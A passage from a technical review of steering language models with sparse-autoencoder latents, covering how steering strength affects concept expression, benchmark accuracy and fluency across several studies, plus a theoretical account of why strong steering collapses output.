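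Much of the apparent improvement was therefore there before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could account for it. Their averaging method is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each answer's marks, then average the results. Arad and colleagues first average each mark over a concept's five test answers, then take the harmonic mean of those averages, so their score is never lower and is often higher. A concept with half its answers broken and half unaffected can score 0 by the first method and 1 by the second. Arad and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while Wu and colleagues used 1.0, and the lower temperature probably reduced the number of broken answers.

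### A strong push for a few tokens

All of these sweeps apply the same strength at every token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, argues that this puts SAE latents at a disadvantage compared with steering vectors computed as the average difference in activations between prompts that call for a behaviour and prompts that don't.

In his tests on school mathematics problems with Gemma 2 2B, a constant coefficient of 600 on one latent's decoder direction made the model write "Since Since Since". A coefficient of 200 kept some accuracy but did worse than he wanted. He therefore let the push fade as the answer grew:

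αₜ = α ÷ (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t counts the tokens already generated, and ω and k set how fast the coefficient shrinks. For the 9B model, Xie used α = 400 and ω = 0.5, with k at 3 or 4. With k = 4, the coefficient is 400 for the first token, 79 for the second and 25 for the third, and it drops below 1 by the eighth. He typically also rescales the steered vector to its original length, so when the coefficient is much larger than that length, the resulting vector points almost entirely along the latent's direction.

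With the fading push, the 2B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school problems, rose from 5.8% to 18.9%. Steering with the activation difference reached 13.0%. But adding the word "Since" to the prompt gave 18.4%, and Xie concludes that steering with the latent works much like adding a guiding word. The push determines the first word or so, and the model generates the rest without it. A starting coefficient of 600 ruins an answer when it is constant but improves it when it lasts a few tokens, so a usable range found with constant steering doesn't carry over to steering that fades.

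Xie also tested formatting instructions on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this time with a constant coefficient of 200. He removed the instruction from the prompt and relied on steering instead. Three latents labelled on Neuronpedia as related to JSON, a data format, produced valid output in 44%, 26% and 0% of cases. A latent labelled as concerning the rules in user agreements made the model write in capitals 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a direct instruction.

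### The best strengths side by side

The table lists the strengths tried in these studies and their findings about which worked best. In the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Arad and colleagues, each concept or latent has its own best factor, so there is no single best factor for the whole set.

| Study and rule | Unit of strength | Strengths tried | Where the best strength fell | Evidence on width and movement |
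|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, addition | Multiple of the latent's maximum | 0.2 to 5 | Chosen for each concept | Concept score peaks inside the grid in earlier layers and rises to its edge in later ones |
| Wu and colleagues, clamping | Multiple of the latent's maximum | 0.4 to 100 | Chosen for each concept | Best factor varies by concept; small and large factors act alike |
| Chalnev and colleagues, addition | Length of the added vector | From 0 to beyond 160 | 100 for the targeted London vector | Texts narrow to one theme above 160 |
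| Soo and colleagues, addition | Length of the added vector | 0 to 300 in the perplexity test | 80 (love, 2B) and 120 (conspiracy, 9B) for their own vectors | Perplexity turns upward near 40 in the 2B model |
| Arad and colleagues, addition | Multiple of the most active latent on the prompt | 0.2 to 20; 0.4 to 100 in the AxBench rerun | 0.2 to 6 in six example latents | 1.6 and 4 for two latents in the same layer |
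| Xie, constant addition | Coefficient on the decoder direction | 200 and 600, among others | 200 used for formatting | Some accuracy on mathematics at 200, collapse at 600 |
| Xie, fading addition | Coefficient at the first token | 400 (9B) and 600 (2B) | Same values | Depends on how fast the push fades |

The units can't be converted into one another without more information. In their formula, Arad and colleagues multiply the factor by the highest activation of any latent on the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues use the steered latent's own maximum. A factor of 4 can therefore be a much larger or smaller intervention in one study than in the other, and in Arad and colleagues' study its size also depends on the prompt. Xie's coefficients of 200 and 600 and Chalnev and colleagues' lengths of 100 and 160 are in nearly the same unit, but they apply to different layers, and activation lengths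 vary with depth.

The studies agree more on the direction of the effects than on the numbers. Coherence or instruction following falls as strength rises, a latent can fail at every strength, and the best strength differs between concepts within one layer. Arad and colleagues give the clearest figures for this difference, with the best strengths of two latents in layer 19 differing by a factor of 2.5. All the evidence comes from Gemma 2 models and their public SAEs, so it shows little about how the best strength varies between model families.

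### Badly chosen latents or badly chosen strengths

Defenders of SAE steering can blame AxBench's low scores on either choice, and these studies allow a partial test of each.

Wu and colleagues chose each concept's strength factor using five answers, which is very few when most answers score zero. If one answer in six scores above zero at a concept's best factor, all five selection answers will score zero 40% of the time, and the choice among the 14 factors is then random. Concepts that steer easily would suffer less. A more careful search would probably raise the average, though by how much is unclear. Too little strength is a poor explanation for the low scores, because the clamping test went up to 100 times the maximum and scored lower still, though its clamp may differ from Anthropic's.

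The sweep by Chalnev and colleagues is a cleaner test, since 256 texts at each strength leave little chance that a poor choice of strength explains a failure. With London, the decoder direction failed at every strength, while their targeted vector reached 0.538 at the same layer of the same model. The model therefore failed to write about London because of the decoder direction itself, rather than the layer or the strength.

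The choice of latent matters, but latents have to be chosen for their effect on the output. Wu and colleagues tried replacing the labelled latent with the one whose activations best separated texts containing the concept from texts without it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so many of the original latents evidently did not match their labels well. The steering score, however, slipped from 0.165 to 0.157. Selecting latents by output score did improve steering in the rerun by Arad and colleagues.

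The filter helps, but it also drops concepts from the average, because AxBench ties each concept to one latent. The filtered score of 0.546 covers only the concepts that this SAE can steer, and a user who wants one of the others gets nothing. Prompting scored 1.075 at the same layer across all 500 concepts. A fair comparison would score prompting on the surviving concepts, with the same judge and averaging rule. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence supports only a limited version of the defence, that the average latent steers badly and a minority steer considerably better. Louapre's carefully chosen latent fits this, since it scored well above AxBench's average but far below a plain prompt.

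### What a single best strength conceals

Arad and colleagues list the best factor for six example latents. Three have an output score of zero, and their best factor is 0.2. The other three steer the model, and their best factors are 1.6, 4 and 6. The average of the six is 2.0, which is far from the best factor for most of them. It is only a third of the best factor for the latent that works best at 6, and a quarter too high for the one that works best at 1.6.

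The values of 0.2 also reflect failed steering rather than a strength that works. Arad and colleagues picked the factor that gave the most concept tokens relative to perplexity. When a latent never produces its tokens, this rule selects the smallest factor in the grid because it does the least harm. Averaging these values with the others mixes latents that need only weak steering with latents that cannot be steered this way. Similarly, a best factor of 5 in a grid that ends at 5 may only mean that the search stopped too soon.

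A best score on its own is just as ambiguous. Chalnev and colleagues multiply a topic score by a coherence score, so a product of 0.06 can come from fluent text that seldom touches the topic (0.1 for topic, 0.6 for coherence) or from broken text full of topic words (0.6 and 0.1). A better steering direction might help the first latent, while clamping the second is already changing the text too much. Their tables, like those of Wu and colleagues and Soo and colleagues, give scores only at the best strength.

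When a sweep is reduced to each latent's best strength and score, the most serious loss for anyone who wants to use a latent is the width of the range of strengths that work. Two latents might both score 0.26 at a length of 80. If one keeps most of that score from 50 to 120, an error of a third in the strength hardly matters. If the other works only between 75 and 85, a different prompt or a longer answer may be enough to push it out of range. Chalnev and colleagues and Soo and colleagues plot the whole curve for each topic, which shows the difference. A table comparing many latents would need two strengths for each one, the lowest at which the concept appears and the highest at which the text stays coherent.

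## Benchmark scores as the strength rises

A steered answer can score well on fluency and still be factually wrong. To look for such damage, researchers clamp a latent at several strengths and test the model at each one on subjects unrelated to the latent's concept. If clamping a latent for gender bias lowers the model's accuracy in chemistry, the clamp has affected more than gender bias. A plot of accuracy against strength should be flat around zero, where the model keeps its general ability, and fall on either side.

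The usual benchmark is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects ranging from mathematics to law. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and grading the answers doesn't require a judge.

### Twenty-nine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Most of the latents related to social bias or politics. They tested the steered model on MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The steering factors ranged from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary, and they tested nine values on MMLU.

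Anthropic's Methods section describes steering as adding a constant in the latent's direction and refers readers to the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet paper for details. In that paper, Templeton and colleagues clamp the latent instead and state the clamped values as multiples of its maximum activation, so a factor of 5 most likely means five times the maximum. Anthropic treats a factor of 0 as the unsteered baseline, which fits addition, because clamping to 0 would switch the latent off. Adding and clamping have the same effect on exam questions that don't activate the latent.

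MMLU accuracy was highest for steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 latents. Results on PubMedQA were similar. Anthropic plots the decline but doesn't give numbers for it, and reports that extreme steering sometimes makes the model unusable.

The shared boundary at 5 is only approximate. Nine factors spread over 40 units lie 5 apart on average, so two latents whose accuracy starts to fall at 6 and at 9 could look alike. The accuracy figures are also noisy, because the researchers estimated them from ten answers to each question. They steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from misreading the question. A flat middle is unsurprising, because theory predicts that the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of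 the strength, which changes little near zero.

Within the flat range, the researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a question set that tests whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes. Moving the factor of a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the latent doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. A latent for presenting multiple perspectives, at a factor of 5, lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

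Answers to political questions changed more over the same range. Clamping a latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and clamping one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the study describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

### Flat curves and idle latents

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic steering results on Llama 3.1 8B. Ronge and colleagues object that a flat accuracy curve doesn't show that steering works, because MMLU scores may stay intact when the latents have little effect on the model at all. In the Eiffel Tower sweep, for example, MMLU accuracy would probably have stayed flat at strengths below the latent's maximum, even though the output never mentioned the tower at those strengths.

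The bias results answer the objection for some of the 29 latents. The anti-abortion latent changed half of the model's answers about abortion at factors where its MMLU accuracy held up. Durmus et al. (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, tried to shift the same answers by prompting. A prompt that generally supported abortion rights produced 12.8% anti-abortion answers, and one that generally opposed them produced 83.0%. The latent's effect at the factors where accuracy held up was therefore about 70% as large as the difference between the two prompts.

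A flat MMLU curve is weak evidence of a usable range if the latent barely affects the topic in its own label. For example, the latent for immigrants taking jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, while the anti-abortion latent changed that share by 21.6%. The immigration latent may have had effects that the study didn't measure, but the accuracy curve can't show them.

A better design records the intended effect and the exam score at the same strengths. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with the ten leading SAE latents for each of several moral themes, and plots the moral response and MMLU accuracy over the same grid of strengths. The study then doubled the width of the grid to look for where accuracy starts to fall, using 2,000 MMLU questions at each strength.

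*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests many steering methods on the Gemma 2 chat models, including SAE decoder directions at 14 factors from 0.2 to 5. Its main plot leaves out strength. The horizontal axis is the concept score, and the vertical axis is the average loss on eleven measures of fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. A latent that does nothing stays near the origin at every strength, so readers can tell it apart from a latent that works without side effects.

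Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes raised MMLU accuracy above the unsteered level. When they reversed the steering direction on the smaller model, some of these gains vanished or became losses. The effect of small random disturbances should not depend on the sign, so the steered concept itself probably interacts with what the exam measures. An average over many latents could look flat even if individual latents raise or lower the score.

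### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the intended effect and the side effects of the same clamps. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and a latent that activates when the model declines a dangerous request. In preliminary tests, the text usually began to change once the clamped value passed 10, so they concentrated on 10 and 12. These are raw activation values, and the study doesn't give the latent's maximum activation, which is needed to convert them to multiples of that maximum.

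The model refused 58.3% of unsafe requests without steering, 90.7% at a strength of 10 and 96.0% at 12. Its refusal rate for harmless requests from the same collection also rose, from 6.0% to 40.6% and then 68.4%. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6% and then 36.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Xie also used, fell from 82.5% to 70.0% and then 35.6%.

The second increase in the clamp, from 10 to 12, raised the refusal of unsafe requests by only about 5 points. But it lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34, and raised refusals of harmless requests by a further 28 points. This one-fifth increase took the model from moderate damage to near-guessing on MMLU.

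O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing to answer an exam question, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Running the model on unsteered SAE reconstructions lowered MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points, so the SAE itself did not cause most of the loss. Clamping a latent for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more than clamping the refusal latent, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

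For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers published a longer sweep of two refusal latents. The table covers one of them, latent 22992. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

| Clamped value | Unsafe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.7% | 67.6% | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| 1.0 | 66.3% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 80.7% |
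| 1.5 | 70.2% | 66.2% | 64.6% | 79.0% |
| 2.0 | 73.1% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| 2.5 | 76.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% |
| 3.0 | 81.0% | 57.6% | 24.0% | 6.8% |
| 4.0 | 88.3% | 27.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 6.0 | 91.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 8.0 | 87.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The refusal rate rises from the smallest clamp onwards, whereas small clamps in the Eiffel Tower sweep had no visible effect. The model already refuses six requests in ten, and this latent strengthens that behavior, so a small clamp may be enough to make it refuse a borderline request. If the threshold differs between requests, as it did between the Eiffel Tower prompts, the average would also rise more smoothly.

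At strengths of 6.0 and 8.0, MMLU accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues extracted the chosen letter from the model's text, so with scores this low, most outputs probably contained no usable answer. The refusal rates in those rows are also hard to interpret, because a classifier may count broken text as a refusal.

Clamping the other Llama latent to 2.5 lowered the MMLU score by about 9 points, roughly as much as clamping to 10 did in Phi-3 Mini.

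### Auto Steer at its default strength

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, such as "be humorous". The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE latents that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each, so it steers several latents at once. The researchers used 14 such descriptions to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, reasoning in writing before each answer. A language model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

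| Model and measure | Unsteered | Behaviour requested in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 |
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| 70B, MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| 70B, coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 |

The paper's headline accuracy drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, are measured from the prompted models to the models steered with Auto Steer. Compared with the unsteered models, the losses are 18 and 12 points. The experiment tested only two strengths, no steering and the tool's recommended setting. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker setting might preserve accuracy and still change the behaviour. The smaller loss on the 70B model could mean that steering harms larger models less, or that the recommended setting is relatively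 weaker for that model.

The results for single descriptions bear on the objection about idle latents, because steering often did the least harm where it changed the answers least. The unsteered models already sounded professional, analytical and diplomatic on exam questions, so steering had little to add and accuracy fell only modestly. With "diplomatic", for example, the 8B model still scored 60.8%. Humour was almost absent from the unsteered answers. Auto Steer produced it, but accuracy dropped to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4.

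### Multiple-choice questions and free writing

Whether damage shows first in an exam or in free writing depends on how severe it is. In the Llama sweep, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, starts to fall slowly at the smallest clamp. Accuracy on GSM8K, which requires the model to write out its working, stays at or above the baseline up to 1.5 and then collapses. At 3.0 the model keeps 85% of its original MMLU score but solves only 7% of the GSM8K problems. The other Llama latent behaves similarly, with MMLU down 15 points and GSM8K down 72 points at 3.0. Someone who checked only MMLU could conclude that 3.0 is a usable strength despite some loss of accuracy.

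The small early gains on GSM8K probably mean little, because passing Phi-3 Mini's activations through the SAE without steering also raised its GSM8K score by 3 points. The early decline on MMLU is also small, but it is more credible because it continues at every step and appears for both latents.

Answer length is the most likely reason for the late collapse. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, but a written solution is a long series of tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. If a clamp gave each token a 0.5% chance of sending the text permanently off course, a one-token answer would stay on course 99.5% of the time, a 128-token answer 53%, and a 512-token answer only 8%. Real errors aren't independent, and a model can recover from some of them, but the calculation shows how damage that rarely affects a one-letter answer can ruin a long one.

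*CorrSteer* (2025), a study of steering with SAE latents that correlate with correct answers, supports this account. Among the answers that steering changed on Gemma 2 2B, the share that went from right to wrong was about 0.2 for MMLU and between 0.57 and 0.74 for GSM8K. The paper attributes this difference between short and long tasks to steering that accumulates over the answer. But length can't fully explain the difference, because the share was 0.41 to 0.50 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

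How researchers score a multiple-choice exam can also hide damage. Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers, so they always get an answer, even if the model would have written gibberish. Accuracy under that method should level off near guessing, whereas the Llama scores, which depend on written answers, fell almost to zero. Anthropic's method, which samples ten answers per question, is between these two. It shows the model becoming less likely to choose the right letter before another letter becomes the most likely, and a sampled answer can also contain no letter.

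Tests of free writing are also limited, because a judge of fluency or coherence doesn't check facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that Phi-3 Mini remained coherent overall while its exam scores fell. In the Auto Steer experiment, the correlation between a response's coherence and its correctness was only about 0.30. Responses with the lowest coherence scores were still correct 30% to 35% of the time, and some fully coherent ones were wrong.

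Steering one of Anthropic's latents caused an intermediate kind of damage. Durmus et al. asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender bias awareness latent at a factor of 5, the edge of the flat range, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment on women in nursing. At a factor of 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching, ending with a garbled word. That text is far from repetition or gibberish, so a lenient fluency judge might pass most of it, but a judge of instruction following would fail it. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues describe endless repetition of a single token at about 100 times the maximum, far beyond the point where MMLU accuracy started to drop.

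Steering doesn't always lower scores on open-ended writing more than scores on multiple-choice questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, without SAE latents, lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, with the largest drop, 16 points, on MMLU. The method steered even neutral text that needed no correction. When clamping a latent, it is safest to run both kinds of test at every strength, with open-ended answers as long as those the model will produce in use.

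## Theory: how strength changes next-token probabilities

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau show in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that much of the pattern seen in strength sweeps, from no effect to breakdown, follows from the arithmetic a model uses to choose its next token. They prove three theorems about a simplified model and one result about full transformers, then compare the predictions with the behavior of eleven language models. Their steering vectors are differences of means (the average activation on texts that express a concept, minus the average on texts that don't), so applying the results to clamped SAE latents requires some further argument.

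### A model reduced to its last step

After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score s. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(z) = exp(s(z)) ÷ Σ exp(s(z′))

The sum runs over all tokens z′. The simplified model keeps this last step and drops the layers before it. Each context (the text so far) has its own vector h, which training can set to any value, and the scores are W·h. The justification is that a large network is flexible enough to fit almost any training data.

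The theory also simplifies the training data. It splits the vocabulary into groups that don't overlap, and each group is a concept. The paper's toy vocabulary has nine letters in three groups: lower-case, capital and Greek. Every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows a context from its own concept with probability a(z), and any other context with a smaller probability b(z). The theory assumes that the model has learned these probabilities exactly. The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words.

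Steering adds α·v to h. Because the scores depend linearly on h, every token's score changes by α·M(z), where

M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over texts with the concept − the same average over texts without it

M(z) is the token's gain, the amount its score changes per unit of strength. A token that is 20 times as likely after text about the concept has a gain of log 20, or about 3. Under the assumptions, every token of the target concept has a positive gain, and every other token has a gain of zero or less. The steered probabilities are

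p(z, α) = p(z)·exp(α·M(z)) ÷ Σ p(z′)·exp(α·M(z′))

All three theorems follow from this formula.

### Three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "bridge", "Golden" and "the", and the steering vector represents the Golden Gate Bridge. For some prompt, the tokens' unsteered scores are 0, −2 and 4 respectively, so the model would almost always write "the". Each unit of strength adds 2 to the score of "bridge" and 3 to the score of "Golden", and doesn't change the score of "the".

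| Strength | "bridge" | "Golden" | "the" | Both concept tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .018 | .002 | .980 | .020 | 0.04 |
| 1 | .114 | .042 | .844 | .156 | 0.35 |
| 2 | .333 | .333 | .333 | .667 | 1.67 |
| 3 | .259 | .705 | .035 | .965 | 2.64 |
| 4 | .119 | .879 | .002 | .998 | 2.87 |

At strength 1 the model still writes "the" 84% of the time. The threshold lies between strengths 1 and 2, where the probability of a concept token rises from 16% to 67%. The probability of "Bridge" peaks just above 2, and at 4 the model writes "Golden" 88% of the time. The scores change smoothly throughout, and nothing inside this model breaks. The three regimes appear because the token probabilities must sum to 1 and depend exponentially on the scores, so a steady lead in score becomes nearly all of the probability.

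The last column, the average gain weighted by the current probabilities, explains the peak. A token's probability changes at the rate

p(z, α) × (M(z) − average gain)

so it rises while the token's gain is above the average and falls once the average has overtaken it. The average itself always rises with strength, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high gains. "Bridge" has a gain of 2, and the average reaches 2 at a strength of 2.23, where the probability of "bridge" is .346.

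Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for any vocabulary in the simplified model. The probability of every token whose gain is neither the highest nor the lowest rises, peaks once and falls. The probabilities of tokens with the highest gain keep rising, and those of tokens with the lowest gain keep falling. Off-target tokens peak earlier than target tokens because the average gain passes their lower gains first. Over some range of strengths, off-target probabilities are therefore falling while target probabilities are still rising. The researchers identify this range as a possible sweet spot, provided that probability has not yet concentrated on a few tokens.

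The position of the peak also depends on the prompt. If a second prompt gave "the" a score of 7 instead of 4, "bridge" would peak at a strength of 3.23, with a probability of only .163. At a strength of 2, a concept token would be 9% likely for the second prompt, compared with 67% for the first. This may be one reason Louapre's two prompts needed different strengths.

### The S-shaped curve for the whole concept

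Individual target tokens can fade while the concept as a whole keeps gaining. The second theorem concerns P, the combined probability of all the target tokens, and is simplest to state in log-odds:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = r + ν(α)

Here r is the unsteered value, and ν(α) grows at a rate equal to the average gain of the target tokens minus the average gain of the rest. In the example, the log-odds at strengths 0 to 4 are −3.9, −1.7, 0.7, 3.3 and 6.1, which is close to a straight line. Converting them back to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Concepts that contain none of the tokens with the highest or lowest gains fade to zero. (The paper's commentary has them returning to their unsteered level, but the limit in its theorem is zero.)

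Other researchers reached the same shape by different routes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and derives log-odds that change in proportion to the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues present their work as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, but Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already proved a related bound. They score behaviour from −1 (never as intended) to +1 (always), and show that a model with an unsteered score of B₀ scores at least

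tanh(k·α + arctanh(B₀))

where k depends on the model and on how well the steering vector separates good answers from bad ones. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1.

Wolf and colleagues also note that when B₀ is very close to −1, the strength has to grow for a while before the behaviour responds. This may be why small clamps had a visible effect with the refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B but not with the Eiffel Tower latent. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds in both cases, refusal of unsafe requests rises from 60% to 80%, while a behaviour that starts at 0.01% rises only to 0.03%, which no reader would notice.

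Sampling further hides the early part of the curve, because a reader sees only the sampled tokens. If a concept word has a 0.01% chance at each position, about 2% of 200-token answers contain it. That share rises to 18% at a 0.1% chance and 87% at a 1% chance. Both increases add about 2.3 to the log-odds, but the first raises the share of answers containing the word by 16 percentage points and the second by 69. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives the same explanation for why concept scores computed from sampled text can look constant while the underlying probabilities are already changing.

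### The cost near zero

The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average surprise of the model on ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of the gains over the tokens that the unsteered model would write, averaged over contexts. If all likely next tokens had the same gain, steering would leave their relative probabilities unchanged and cost nothing. In the three-token example, V is about 0.092. The cross-entropy rises by 0.0005 at strength 0.1 and by 0.0021 at 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the cost. The approximation fails quickly after that. At strength 2 the formula gives 0.18, and the true increase is 0.99.

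The curve is flat at the bottom because the model has learned the data perfectly, so any small change can only make it worse and the first-order effect is zero. On text that the model predicts imperfectly, the same derivation leaves a term proportional to α, so weak steering in one direction helps and equally weak steering in the opposite direction hurts. This would fit the finding by Yang and colleagues that some of the MMLU gains from weak steering depended on its direction. The paper's statement that steering necessarily degrades performance therefore holds for the data a model was fitted to, but not for every benchmark.

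Using cross-entropy to measure damage also counts the intended effect as damage. In the example, the whole increase comes from probability moving from "the" to "bridge" and "Golden", which is what the steering was meant to do. Even a perfectly fluent model would have higher cross-entropy on ordinary web text if it talked about a bridge at every opportunity.

Wolf and colleagues prove a similar bound for helpfulness, which they define as the probability of a correct answer. They assume that when the question is unrelated to the behaviour, steering changes the scores of the likely answers at random. Near zero, the bound falls with the square of the strength while the desired behaviour improves roughly linearly, so over some range steering improves the behaviour more than it reduces helpfulness. But a concept that starts out very rare becomes noticeably more likely only at strengths where the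 loss of helpfulness is no longer small. This may be why Louapre's best setting for the Eiffel Tower already damaged fluency.

### The limit at very high strength

In the simplified model, a token's score can grow forever. Real transformers rescale the vector before computing the scores, which changes what happens at high strength. A normalization step, written LN, divides the vector by its own length and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. In the version called RMSNorm,

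LN(h) = √n · (h ÷ ‖h‖) ⊙ γ

where n is the number of entries, γ holds the constants and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling h leaves LN(h) unchanged, so only the vector's direction matters. Each layer also normalizes its input before processing it.

When a researcher adds α·v at one layer, the residual stream carries it forward to the end, and the final scores are

LN(h + α·v + R(α)) · W

Here h is the activation before steering, and R(α) collects everything that the later layers add. Because these layers work on normalized inputs, R(α) stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. For large α, the term α·v therefore dwarfs both h and R(α), and the scores approach

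LN(v) · W

The formula no longer contains the prompt, so every prompt leads to the same next-token probabilities, which depend only on the steering direction. Cross-entropy therefore levels off. In the three-token example, which has no normalization, it would keep rising by almost 3 for each extra unit of strength.

This result describes a limit and doesn't give the strength at which a model gets close to it, but relative strength provides a rough idea. Suppose two prompts produce activations of equal length that are perpendicular to each other and to v. After steering at relative strength s, the cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) is

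s² ÷ (1 + s²)

If two activations of equal norm start out orthogonal to each other and to the steering vector, adding that vector to both gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25 at Louapre's best relative strength, 0.57. The similarity rises to 0.5 at a relative strength of 1, 0.9 at 3 and 0.99 at 10. Real activations share a common component, so they are already somewhat similar before steering.

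By the same argument, the prompt should stop affecting the output at a lower strength than the later layers do, though this prediction isn't explicit in the paper. Once the normalized activations are similar at every position, each later layer receives nearly the same input whatever the prompt, so it adds nearly the same output. At intermediate strengths, the text should therefore no longer depend on the prompt, but the later layers should still shape it. Only at higher strengths would α·v be much larger than their contribution.

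### Why clamping has the same limit

Clamping a latent to c differs from adding c times its decoder direction d only by the term −f(x)·d, where f(x) is the latent's natural activation. The clamp doesn't affect the earlier layers, which produce the activation x at the clamped layer. Those layers also normalize their inputs, so the length of x is bounded. The encoder computes f(x) from x with fixed weights, so f(x) is bounded too. As c grows, f(x)·d becomes negligible, as h and R(α) do, and the scores approach LN(d)·W.

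On text like that used to find the latent's maximum, f(x) is at most 1/k of c when the clamp value c is k times that maximum. At ten times the maximum, clamping and adding therefore differ by at most a tenth of the added vector.

The limit holds only if the steering vector is nonzero at every position, as it is with the usual clamp. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, clamps the latent on all tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token. The variant in Louapre's public demo subtracts the projection x · d instead of f(x), but the projection is also bounded, so the limit is the same. A strong negative clamp leads to a different fixed distribution, LN(−d)·W, which is also independent of the prompt.

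### From the limit to repetition

The theorem covers only a single next token, so extending it to explain repetitive text is an inference. If the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the context, each token is an independent draw from the same distribution. When one token holds most of the probability, the text repeats it. With "Golden" at 88%, as at strength 4 in the example, an average run of "Golden" would last about eight tokens. If many tokens share the probability, the text is a random sequence of words.

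*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports two kinds of breakdown that fit these two cases, though it doesn't connect either to a limiting distribution. Some models repeated a word, as in "contentment contentment". The perplexity of their output, measured by another language model, fell as the steering became stronger, because repeated words are easy to predict. For the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 when the strength rose tenfold. Other models produced incoherent text with high perplexity, often mixed with words from other languages.

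*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Its steering vector was meant to make a model use analogies, but at a strength of 2 or more the output collapsed into the single token "Imagine". The vector had a substantial component along that token's row of W, so adding more of the vector directly raised the token's score. Removing the components along the rows of such tokens suppressed the collapse by 75% to 92% and kept the intended effect. This shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%, but by the Pythagorean theorem the removed part was still 14% to 31% as long as the whole vector, which is enough to dominate at high strength. The remaining 8% to 25% of failures must have had another cause or involved another token.

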